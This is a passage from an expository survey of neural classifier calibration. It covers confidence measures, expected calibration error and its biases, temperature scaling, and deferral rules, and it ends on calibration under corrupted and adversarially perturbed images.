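# Calibration of neural classifiers under distribution shift and adversarial inputs

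## Confidence, calibration and changed inputs

Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's confidence in its predictions and the share of them that are correct. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Neural networks that classify images or text also produce confidence scores, which people who build systems around these networks would like to treat as probabilities. Researchers usually check calibration on test data that resemble the training data. A classifier that was calibrated on the test set may no longer be calibrated when a lens gets dirty, a hospital buys a new scanner, or somebody deliberately alters an image.

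### From logits to confidence

For each input, a classifier with K classes computes K raw scores, one per class. These are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

softmax(z)ₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The softmax probabilities are positive and sum to 1. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them multiplies the numerator and denominator of each probability by the same factor. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. If the logits for cat, dog and fox are 3, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 23.80. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the classifier predicts "cat" with confidence 0.844.

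This arithmetic does not guarantee that 0.844 is the chance that the animal is a cat. Training gives some reason to hope that it is, because the usual losses are "proper scoring rules", which reach their minimum at a perfectly calibrated model if data is unlimited. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) point this out in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* and add that in practice overfitting and a mismatch between model and data can still leave calibration poor.

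### What calibration requires

Write Ŷ for the predicted class, Y for the true class and P̂ for the confidence. A classifier has top-label calibration if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

A calibrated classifier should be correct on 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8. It is overconfident at that level if only 65 are correct, and underconfident if 95 are. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) concede in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that no real classifier meets this condition exactly. Researchers also cannot check it with a finite test set, because confidence varies continuously, so they group predictions of similar confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy. This average is the expected calibration error (ECE).

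The condition concerns only the top label's probability, one of the K that the classifier outputs. In *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) define a stronger condition that covers the whole probability vector. Whenever the classifier outputs a vector q, the true classes should occur with exactly the frequencies in q, so that P(Y = k | output = q) = qₖ for every class k. They illustrate the difference with a car's camera. Two classifiers both give 0.9 to "no creature", but one gives the remaining 0.1 to "person" and the other gives it to "animal". A test of the top label treats these outputs as identical, although a careful driver would treat a possible person differently from a possible animal.

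They also construct a three-class classifier that passes the weak test and fails the strict one. It outputs six different probability vectors equally often, each with 0.6 on its top class, and across all six the top class is correct 60% of the time. But when the output is (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the true class frequencies are 0, 0.7 and 0.3. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) notes that for the output (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), top-label calibration guarantees only that inputs with a top probability of 40% belong to the predicted class 40% of the time. It guarantees nothing about the two values of 0.3.

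The weak condition is used mostly because the strict one requires too much data. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, describe the strict version as infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five classes. They propose a compromise that conditions on the predicted class as well as the confidence, and motivate it with an example of two equally common kinds of patient. The classifier diagnoses one kind with disease 1 and the other with disease 2, both with confidence 0.6. The first diagnosis is right 20% of the time and the second is always right. Average accuracy is therefore 60% and the weak condition holds, even though the confidence is off by 40 percentage points for both groups.

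A milder version of this happens in real networks. Gupta and Ramdas tested a ResNet-50, a deep image network, on the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 image set. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, average confidence and overall accuracy nearly agreed. Accuracy was about 0.2 when the network predicted one particular class and about 0.9 when it predicted another. (The names are a trap here. Gupta and Ramdas call the weak condition "confidence calibration" and keep "top-label" for their own version, while Minderer and colleagues use "top-label" for the weak one.)

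### Calibration without accuracy, and accuracy without calibration

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies. With 1,000 equally common classes, its confidence is always 0.1%, which exactly matches its accuracy.

Models can also be underconfident. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports on SmolVLM2-500M, a small model that answers questions about images. On a task built from the COCO photograph collection, it was right 92.2% of the time, but most of its confidences lay between 0.37 and 0.63, giving an ECE of 0.431. On a different question-answering task, the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B was overconfident. It gave nearly every answer a confidence of 0.999 and had an ECE of 0.443, which implies an accuracy of roughly 56%. This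 uniformity may come partly from how the experimenters computed confidence from very short answers, but confidences that barely vary still cannot help users identify doubtful answers.

### Deferring to a person

One of the main uses of a classifier's confidence is to pick out doubtful cases. Minderer and colleagues give the example of a medical system that sends images with low-confidence predictions to a physician. Such a system would not send the physician images that it misclassifies with high confidence.

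*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) sets out Chow's rule, the classical rule for such systems. Suppose a wrong prediction incurs a loss of 1 and a referral incurs a loss of c, with c below 0.5. The expected loss from predicting is the probability of being wrong, so the system should refer a case whenever the true probability of the most likely class is at most 1 − c. If c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8.

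Suppose an overconfident network assigns 0.9 confidence to each scan in a batch but is right on only 70% of them. Every scan clears the threshold, so the average loss is 0.3 per scan, compared with 0.2 for a referral. Underconfidence wastes the physician's time. At the same threshold, SmolVLM2-500M would refer nearly all of the COCO cases, even though it got most of them right. Charoenphakdee and colleagues observe that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold the true probability falls, so some calibration errors, such as mistaking 0.88 for 0.96, don't change the decision.

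Physicians also make mistakes. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) derives the best rule for that situation, which is to follow whichever of the model and the available experts is most likely to be right. Applying this rule requires calibrated confidence, because a model's confidence of 0.9 can be compared with a physician's 85% accuracy only if the model is right 90% of the time at that confidence.

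Calibration matters much less when a classifier refers a fixed share of cases for review than when it refers every case below a fixed confidence threshold. If a clinic reviews the tenth of its scans with the lowest confidence, only the order of the confidences affects which scans it picks. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with one that ranks cases perfectly. With perfect ranking, a classifier that is right on 90% of cases could refer the 10% it gets wrong and make no errors on the rest. Real systems fall short of this, and the paper finds that rescaling confidences after training does little to close the gap, because it rarely changes which cases rank lowest. Distribution shift separately widens the gap.

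### The overconfident networks of 2017

Work from 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class problems. The modern literature begins with Guo and colleagues, who tested the much larger networks of 2017 and found that most were not well calibrated. Their clearest comparison uses CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer network of 1990s design, had an error rate of 44.92% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet cut the error rate to 27.83%, but its ECE was 16.53%, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Across their image and text datasets, ECE was typically between 4% and 10%.

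Guo and colleagues then varied one factor at a time. Calibration worsened when networks were deeper or wider, used batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training), or had less weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They described a plausible mechanism but did not claim to have shown causes. Once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by raising its confidence. In one run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test data rose, so the network's classifications became more accurate as its probabilities got worse.

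Large networks are not always overconfident. Minderer and colleagues found that several newer families were both accurate and well calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that three more recent image models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, tend to be underconfident on ordinary test images.

### Temperature scaling

The remedy Guo and colleagues recommended is a single division. Temperature scaling replaces softmax(z) with softmax(z/T), where T is a positive number shared by all inputs and classes. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities together and lowers confidence; a T below 1 does the reverse. For the animal example:

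| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 0.844 | 0.629 |
| Dog | 1 | 0.114 | 0.231 |
| Fox | 0 | 0.042 | 0.140 |

The order of the classes stays the same, so the prediction and the accuracy do too.

The developer chooses T using labelled examples that the network did not train on. The best value makes their true labels most likely, which is the same as minimising the average of −log(probability given to the true class). Suppose every held-out input produced the logits 3, 1 and 0 in some order, and the top-scoring class was correct 63% of the time, the second 23% and the third 14%. This average loss is about 1.05 at T = 1 and 0.90 at T = 2. T = 2 is almost exactly the best value because the rescaled probabilities then match the observed frequencies.

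Logits vary from input to input, so no single temperature T suits them all, but the best overall value is easy to find. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that the loss is convex in 1/T and has a single minimum as long as the network gets at least one held-out example wrong. If it gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and fitting T pushes every confidence towards 1, which is a real risk when the held-out set is small. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes a prediction, and they trace the idea to a test of calibration that David Cox published in 1958.

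For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method that fits a full matrix of weights to the logits, overfitted the held-out data and raised ECE to 25.49%. The advantage of temperature scaling depends partly on what is measured. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) cites work in which temperature scaling is better calibrated than vector scaling (one weight per class) on the top label, but worse when the probabilities of every class are tested.

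Guo and colleagues assumed that the training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution. A temperature fitted to clean images is therefore not guaranteed to work on blurred ones. Hekler and colleagues found that the correction can do harm under severe shift.

### Kinds of changed input

Some shifted inputs, such as a blurred photograph of a dog, look different from the training data but still belong to one of the known classes. Each has a right answer, so accuracy and calibration are still well defined. If the frequency of the inputs changes but the right answer for each stays the same, the shift is a covariate shift. Minderer and colleagues use several test sets of shifted images derived from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One contains photographs with synthetic blur, pixelation and compression artefacts, and another contains cartoons, sculptures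 and other renditions instead of photographs.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input belongs to none of the classes a model can predict, as when a classifier of dog breeds receives a chest X-ray. Every prediction on such inputs is wrong, so calibration on them alone would require zero confidence. A softmax cannot produce this, because the largest of K probabilities is always at least 1/K. The sensible test is whether confidence is markedly lower on OOD inputs than on familiar ones. Some papers use the term differently, and Minderer and colleagues apply it to shifted images of known classes.

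*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary who may move each input x to any point x′ within a distance ε, the perturbation budget, and who picks the point that does the most damage. Blur and noise, by contrast, are applied to an image without regard to the model. (In this paper, as in learning theory generally, a "calibrated loss" is a training loss whose minimisation at each input also minimises classification error, which is a different matter from whether confidence matches accuracy.) ImageNet-A, one of the test sets in Minderer and colleagues' study, contains images that people can classify, selected because they are hard for a particular ResNet-50. These count as shifted inputs because, although the selection is adversarial, nobody perturbed the images within a budget.

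A budget needs a measure of distance. Write δ = x′ − x for the change, with one entry for each number in the input. Two measures are standard:

- The maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single entry.
- The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), is the ordinary straight-line distance, where d is the number of entries.

A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. If the colour values are on a scale from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8/255 (about 0.031) produces a change with a maximum norm of about 0.031 and a Euclidean norm of about 1.74. Changing a single value by 0.5 produces a change with both norms equal to 0.5. A maximum-norm budget of 8/255 therefore allows an attacker to make only the first change, while a Euclidean budget of 1 allows only the second.

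## How calibration is measured, and where the measures mislead

Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual summary of how far confidence departs from accuracy, weights each group of predictions with similar confidence, called a bin, by its share of the total:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. The most common version uses 15 equal-width bins, according to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020).

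### A worked example

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions on ordinary test images and 1,000 on shifted ones, and reports only two levels of confidence.

| Test set | Predictions | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 600 | 0.95 | 0.90 | +0.05 |
| Clean | 400 | 0.65 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| Shifted | 500 | 0.95 | 0.70 | +0.25 |
| Shifted | 500 | 0.65 | 0.45 | +0.20 |

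The clean set has an ECE of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05. The shifted set has an ECE of 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.225.

A reliability diagram plots these numbers, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. The clean set has one point slightly below the diagonal (overconfident) and one slightly above it (underconfident), while both shifted points are well below. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) recommends placing each point at the bin's average confidence rather than at the bin's centre, which is misleading when most of the predictions in the bin are close to one end.

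Without the absolute value bars, the formula gives a signed gap, which is mean confidence minus overall accuracy. On the clean set this is 0.83 − 0.82 = 0.01, so the classifier looks almost perfectly calibrated even though each group is off by 0.05. The errors have opposite signs and mostly cancel. On the shifted set they have the same sign, so the signed gap equals the ECE, 0.225. As Lane notes, a signed gap smaller in size than the ECE means that the classifier is overconfident in some ranges and underconfident in others.

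The signed gap can never be larger in size than the ECE, because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values:

ECE ≥ |mean confidence − overall accuracy|

If a classifier's mean confidence stays at 0.83 under distribution shift while its accuracy falls to 0.50, its ECE must be at least 0.33, however the predictions are binned.

### Wide bins and empty bins

Errors can also cancel inside a bin. If one wide bin held all 1,000 clean predictions, the ECE would drop from 0.05 to 0.01. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* proves that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. It also proves that for any set of bins there is a case where the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. The gap was smaller in its experiments. With 15 bins, a recalibrated VGG16 image network had a root-mean-square calibration error of about 0.02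 on ImageNet, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

Narrow bins tend to overstate ECE because each holds few predictions. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has 20 predictions in a bin, all at confidence 0.8, the expected number of correct answers is 16, but chance will often produce 14 or 18, and the average distance between observed accuracy and 0.8 is about 0.07. ECE counts deviations in either direction as positive, so they don't average out across bins. If every bin looked like this one, the classifier would have an ECE of about 0.07, compared with about 0.007 if each bin held 2,000 predictions.

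To measure this bias, Roelofs and colleagues needed models whose true calibration error they knew, so they fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten trained image networks, calculated the curves' calibration error, and drew artificial test sets from them. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. In another simulation, which allowed 5% false alarms, detecting a miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 samples, and with fewer than 500 the miscalibration had to exceed 10% to be detected reliably. Small differences in ECE on a few hundred shifted images therefore mean very little. Comparing an ECE from a large clean test set with one from a small shifted set is also unsafe, because the smaller set tends to have the higher ECE even if calibration is the same.

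The bias can change which recalibration method a developer picks. For each of the ten networks, Roelofs and colleagues chose the best of three methods twice, once using the standard ECE and once using their best estimate of the true calibration error. The two choices matched for only three networks.

Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of predictions, whereas equal-width bins divide the confidence scale into equal intervals. Modern networks give most of their predictions a confidence near 1, so with equal widths one or two bins hold most of the data and the rest are nearly empty. Equal-mass bins had lower bias in all of Roelofs and colleagues' comparisons on realistic outputs. However, an equal-mass bin in a sparse region may be very wide, and errors can then cancel inside it.

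A debiased estimator goes further and subtracts the error that chance alone would produce. It works with squared gaps, and *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* gives the formula:

Σ_b (n_b / N) × [ (conf(b) − acc(b))² − acc(b)(1 − acc(b)) / (n_b − 1) ]

Suppose 14 of the 20 predictions at confidence 0.8 are correct. The squared gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.01, and the debiased estimator subtracts a correction of 0.7 × 0.3 / 19 ≈ 0.011, so the bin contributes slightly less than zero. Chance alone would produce a gap of about this size. With the correction, the number of samples needed for a good estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins; without it, the number grows in proportion to the bins. Roelofs and colleagues propose an alternative that keeps adding equal-mass bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. In their simulations, the debiased estimator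 did better on perfectly calibrated models, and the alternative did better on miscalibrated ones.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) states that no estimator of the squared calibration error can be reliable for every possible model and dataset. Estimation therefore requires some assumption, such as that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence. *V-ECE* (2026) treats estimation as learning the best possible correction to the model's outputs and counts the resulting reduction in loss as the calibration error, so the estimate depends on how well the correction has been learned.

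### Other ways to add up the gaps

Standard ECE uses only the probability of the predicted class. Classwise calibration error repeats the calculation for each of the K classes and averages the results. For the class "dog", it bins every input by the probability given to "dog", then compares the average probability in each bin with the share of inputs in that bin that are dogs. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) introduced adaptive calibration error, which does the same with equal-mass bins. Both measures work poorly with many classes, because nearly all of the 1,000 probabilities for an ImageNet photograph are close to zero and their tiny gaps pull down the average. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01.

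The choice of measure can change both how much a recalibration method appears to help and how it ranks against others. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin on held-out data. On ImageNet it cut the standard ECE by 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015, but cut the error measured separately for each class by only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181. A method that works by adjusting bins will score well on a measure built from the same kind of bins. Nixon and colleagues also ranked recalibration methods using different numbers of bins, from 10 to 50. The average rank correlation was 0.59 for equal-mass bins and 0.37 for equal-width bins, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

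Bins also have hard edges, so a confidence that moves from 0.799 to 0.801 may change bins and make the ECE jump. *Soft-binned* ECE divides each prediction among several bins, with most of its weight on the nearest. Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, designed it so that a network could be trained to reduce its own calibration error. Ordinary ECE cannot be used this way because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Kernel methods drop the bins and estimate accuracy at each confidence from a weighted average of nearby predictions. They still require a choice of how wide a range to average over, although Lane describes one "smooth ECE" that sets this width automatically.

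The Kolmogorov-Smirnov calibration error needs neither bins nor a width. It sorts predictions by confidence, keeps running totals of confidence and of correct answers, and takes the largest absolute difference between the two totals, divided by N. In the clean example, the 400 predictions at 0.65 bring the difference to −0.02, and the 600 at 0.95 then raise it to +0.01, so the error is 0.02 (assuming that right and wrong answers are evenly mixed within each group). In the shifted example it is 0.225. Opposite errors can still partly cancel, which is why the clean set's error is 0.02 here but its ECE is 0.05. Lane cites a comparison in which only this measure and the square root of the Brier score gave consistent values as the dataset size changed.

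### The Brier score and log-likelihood

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened. Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023), in *Calibration of Neural Networks*, write it as

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

where pᵢₖ is the probability given to class k for input i, and yᵢₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If a classifier gives cat, dog and fox probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, the score is 0.04 when the animal is a cat and 1.50 when it is a dog. The scale runs from 0 to 2, but many authors divide by the number of classes, so Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable.

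The Brier score needs no bins and, like the usual training losses, is a proper scoring rule. Its simple form also makes it easier to bound under attack. A certified Brier score is a proven upper bound on the score under any perturbation within a set limit.

The score combines calibration with other things, and a classical decomposition separates them. It is easiest to follow in a two-outcome version that asks only whether the predicted class was right. Write a for the overall accuracy. Then Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

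- reliability = Σ_b (n_b / N)(conf(b) − acc(b))², the squared calibration error, which should be low
- resolution = Σ_b (n_b / N)(acc(b) − a)², the extent to which different confidences go with different accuracies, which should be high
- uncertainty = a(1 − a), the score from always stating the overall accuracy.

For the two test sets this gives:

| Measure | Clean | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.050 | 0.225 |
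| Reliability | 0.0025 | 0.0512 |
| Resolution | 0.0096 | 0.0156 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1476 | 0.2444 |
| Brier score | 0.1405 | 0.2800 |
| Average log loss | 0.454 | 0.853 |

The Brier score doubles under shift, but only about a third of the increase comes from worse calibration. Most of it comes from the uncertainty term, which rises because accuracy falls from 0.82 to 0.575. The uncertainty term depends on the model as well as the data here, because the outcome is whether the model was right. In the usual version, the outcomes are the true classes, so the term depends only on the data. A higher Brier score under shift is therefore not, by itself, evidence that calibration has got worse.

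The decomposition is exact here because all predictions in a bin share one confidence. Real networks rarely output the same value twice. Lane points out that if every value is different, resolution and uncertainty cancel and reliability equals the whole score. The split is then useless unless one groups the predictions, which brings back the problems of binning.

Log-likelihood is the other common score. Temperature scaling minimises its negative average, log loss, which penalises confident errors heavily. In the two-outcome version, a wrong answer at confidence 0.95 has a loss of 3.00, and one at 0.65 has a loss of 1.05. On the shifted set, the predictions at 0.95 have a higher average loss than those at 0.65 (0.93 against 0.77), even though more of them are correct. The loss has no upper limit and becomes infinite when the true class is given a probability of zero. Lane warns that a few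 wrongly labelled examples can therefore dominate the result.

### A perfect score for a useless classifier

The model described earlier that always outputs the class frequencies has an ECE of zero. Replacing every confidence in the clean example with 0.82, while keeping the predictions, also lowers the ECE from 0.05 to 0, but the confidences no longer distinguish safer predictions from riskier ones. Resolution falls to zero and the Brier score rises from 0.1405 to 0.1476, so the original classifier is better by the Brier score. On the shifted set, a constant confidence has the better Brier score (0.244 against 0.280), because the original classifier's overconfidence adds more to its score than separating the two groups subtracts.

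*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of scientific question answering, notes that when a model's confidences collapse into a narrow range, ECE depends mostly on the model's accuracy and is low if that accuracy happens to be near the range. *JUCAL* (2026) reports a comparison of calibration methods in which calibrate-then-pool came second overall on measures other than ECE but was among the worst on ECE.

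### When accuracy approaches zero

A strong adversarial attack can make a classifier wrong on every test input. Accuracy is then zero in each bin, so each bin's gap equals its confidence, and ECE equals mean confidence. More generally, if accuracy under attack is a, ECE is within a of mean confidence. At 2% accuracy, an ECE of 0.90 shows little more than that mean confidence is between 0.88 and 0.92.

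Mean confidence on wrong answers is useful, but it can fall because a model has become less confident about everything, and ECE does not distinguish this from a model that has become less confident specifically on its errors. Suppose an attack leaves two models each classifying 100 of 1,000 inputs correctly. Model P gives those 100 a confidence of 0.9 and the 900 errors a confidence of 0.5, so its ECE is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.46. Model Q gives every input 0.54, which is P's mean confidence, and its ECE is 0.44. Q has the better ECE, but a user of P could avoid every error by accepting only answers above 0.6, while no threshold would separate Q's correct answers from its errors.

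Ranking measures capture the difference. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), applied to confidence, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for P and 0.5 for Q, the same as for pure guessing. In the earlier example, AUROC is 0.66 on the clean set and 0.63 on the shifted set, so confidence separates right answers from wrong ones nearly as well after the shift, even though ECE more than quadrupled.

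Selective-prediction measures describe the same ability in terms closer to how a classifier is used. The classifier answers only the cases where its confidence is highest, and the evaluator records the share of cases answered, called coverage, and the error rate on those answers. On the clean set, answering only the cases with a confidence of 0.95 reduces the error rate from 18% to 10%, at 60% coverage. On the shifted set, the same rule reduces the error rate from 42.5% to 30%, at 50% coverage. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate at every level of coverage, and the area under it summarises the curve in one number.

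Halving every confidence leaves AUROC and the risk-coverage curve unchanged, but it would make a system that refers cases below a fixed confidence threshold refer far too many. AUROC is also undefined when every prediction is wrong, because there are no correct predictions to compare with the wrong ones. A test set that mixes clean and attacked inputs restores the comparison.

### Measures of robustness

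Two further measures describe how accuracy holds up and do not involve confidence at all. Mean corruption error is the standard summary for ImageNet photographs with artificial blur, noise and similar damage. For each type of corruption, the tester adds up the model's error rates at five levels of severity and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The mean corruption error is the average of these ratios over all types. If a model's error rates add up to half of AlexNet's for blur and three quarters for noise, and these are the only types, its mean corruption error is 62.5%. Dividing by a fixed reference stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. (The abbreviation mCE is easily confused with MCE, the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin.)

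Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier gets right under a stated attack and perturbation budget. If it classifies 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly and the attack succeeds on 400 of those, its robust accuracy is 50%. This is an upper limit on its accuracy against the best possible attacker, because a stronger attack with the same budget might find errors that this one missed.

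### What counts as the correct answer

Every measure so far scores predictions against a single right answer for each input. But people often disagree about what a small, blurry photograph shows or whether one sentence implies another. If 60% of people see a cat and 40% see a dog, the dataset's label will probably be "cat". A classifier that gives "cat" a confidence of 0.95 then gets a better score than one that gives it 0.6, even though 0.6 exactly matches the share of people who see a cat.

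Dogah measured how much this matters for temperature scaling in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, a single-author preprint from July 2026 that uses two datasets recording many people's answers. CIFAR-10H has about 51 labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. ChaosNLI has 100 judgments for each of its sentence pairs, which were chosen for their ambiguity from two older collections, SNLI and MNLI. Dogah trained three sizes of ResNet on the images and used three BERT-type language models on each half of ChaosNLI, for a total of nine configurations.

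For each of the nine configurations, he fitted the usual temperature on held-out examples with a single label. He then fitted an "oracle" temperature to the distributions of human answers in half of the test set, and used the other half to compare the two temperatures by their Brier scores against human answers. The usual temperature scored worse in all nine configurations, by 0.002 to 0.134, with an average difference of 0.003 for images and 0.079 for text. The oracle temperature was always higher, about 1.3 times the usual one for images and 2.2 to 3.5 times for text, so confidence that seemed right when measured against single labels was too high when measured against human answers. Isotonic regression, a more flexible recalibration method, showed the same pattern.

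The direction of this result is expected, because Dogah fitted the oracle to the same score he used to measure the difference. The sizes of the differences are more informative, but disagreement may not fully explain them. On the MNLI half, the oracle temperature reduced ECE from 0.241 to 0.041 for DistilBERT, the smallest language model. If that ECE is measured against majority labels, as it is for the images, the usual temperature fitted these sentence pairs badly even when each was treated as having a single right answer. Some of the difference would then come from ordinary distribution shift between typical validation examples and unusually ambiguous ones.

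Dogah also claims that the difference grows with model size, but the evidence for this is weak. On the images, the difference rises only from 0.002 to 0.003. On the SNLI half, it rises from 0.045 to 0.053, but the largest model is the least accurate, at 53% compared with 75% for the smallest. On the MNLI half, the order reverses. Dogah sets that half aside because accuracy was only 50–53%, which he calls near chance, although uniform guessing among three classes would give 33%. He keeps the SNLI result even though the largest model was no more accurate there.

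*Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) finds that a larger test set does not correct standard ECE when the labels are themselves probabilities. In a simulation, a model with zero error on a measure designed for such labels had a standard ECE of about 0.115 with both 500 and 10,000 examples. The larger test set reduced only the random variation in that figure.

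## Controlled experiments with corrupted images

Images from a new camera differ from the training data in many ways, including the lighting, the mix of classes and how hard each picture is to recognise. If calibration gets worse on them, it is hard to tell which difference is responsible. Corruption test sets remove most of this ambiguity because they damage labelled test images by known amounts.

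### Building a corruption test set

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced the standard sets. For ImageNet-C they wrote 15 algorithms that damage a photograph and ran each at five severities on the ImageNet validation images, producing 75 corrupted copies of the set. The corruptions belong to four families:

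- Noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (coloured specks, which bit errors can cause).
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the severities as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". Some of the algorithms include random variation; for example, each photograph gets its own fog cloud. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has a version of the set that fixes the random numbers, so everyone who generates it gets the same images.

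CIFAR-10-C applies the same treatment to the CIFAR-10 test set. According to its data page, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), the same 10,000 test images appear at each severity, with one label file for all of them. The original images, labels and class proportions therefore stay fixed as severity increases. If a network's ECE rises from 0.03 at severity 1 to 0.20 at severity 5, the increase cannot be due to harder photographs, rarer classes or a smaller sample.

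The control is not perfect. The ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a noisy image also has slight compression damage. Severity 3 of one corruption is not equivalent to severity 3 of another, since fog tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does. And if snow completely covers a dog, the label is still "dog" even though nobody could recognize it. Calibration still makes sense for such images, because a network that is right on 20% of them should have a confidence of 0.2 on them.

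Hendrycks and Dietterich studied accuracy and the stability of predictions. They left predicted probabilities out of their stability measure because networks differ in calibration. A ResNet-50 had a lower error rate than the older AlexNet on both clean images (23.9% against 43.5%) and corrupted ones, but corruption raised ResNet-50's error rate slightly more than AlexNet's.

### Seven methods under increasing damage

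Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, used the corrupted images to measure calibration. Later work followed their procedure, and *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization* (2020) does so closely. Ovadia and Nado's team trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, using no corrupted images, and tested both on 16 corruptions at five severities, which gave 80 corrupted test sets for each network. (The 16 included Gaussian blur, one of four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning.) They also trained LeNet on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested it on digits that they had rotated or moved sideways.

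Accuracy was bound to fall. Snoek and Nado (2020), in *Can You Trust Your Model’s Uncertainty?*, a blog post about the study, explain that confidence should ideally fall with it, which would leave ECE unchanged. The study compared seven ways of producing confidence:

| Method | Source of the probabilities | Compute per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | The softmax output of one network | One pass |
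| Temperature scaling | The same network, with its logits divided by a temperature fitted on clean held-out data | One pass |
| Dropout | The average of many predictions, each with a random share of the network's units switched off | One pass per sample |
| Deep ensemble | The average of ten networks trained from different random starting weights | Ten passes |
| Stochastic variational inference (SVI) | The average of many predictions, each with weights drawn from learned probability distributions | One pass per sample |
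| Last-layer dropout | Dropout just before the final layer only | One pass, plus repeats of the final layer |
| Last-layer SVI | SVI in the final layer only | One pass, plus repeats of the final layer |

On MNIST digits, all seven methods lost accuracy at similar rates, but their Brier scores differed. SVI had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set but the best Brier score under heavy shift, because it made fewer confident errors. Nearly every method except the plain network beat temperature scaling. The rotated digits are a less clean test than the corrupted photographs because a 6 turned far enough becomes a 9, which makes its original label wrong.

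Ovadia and colleagues summarise their results on the photographs by quartiles. Each method has 80 ECE values per dataset, one for each corrupted set, and the worst quarter of these values lie above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
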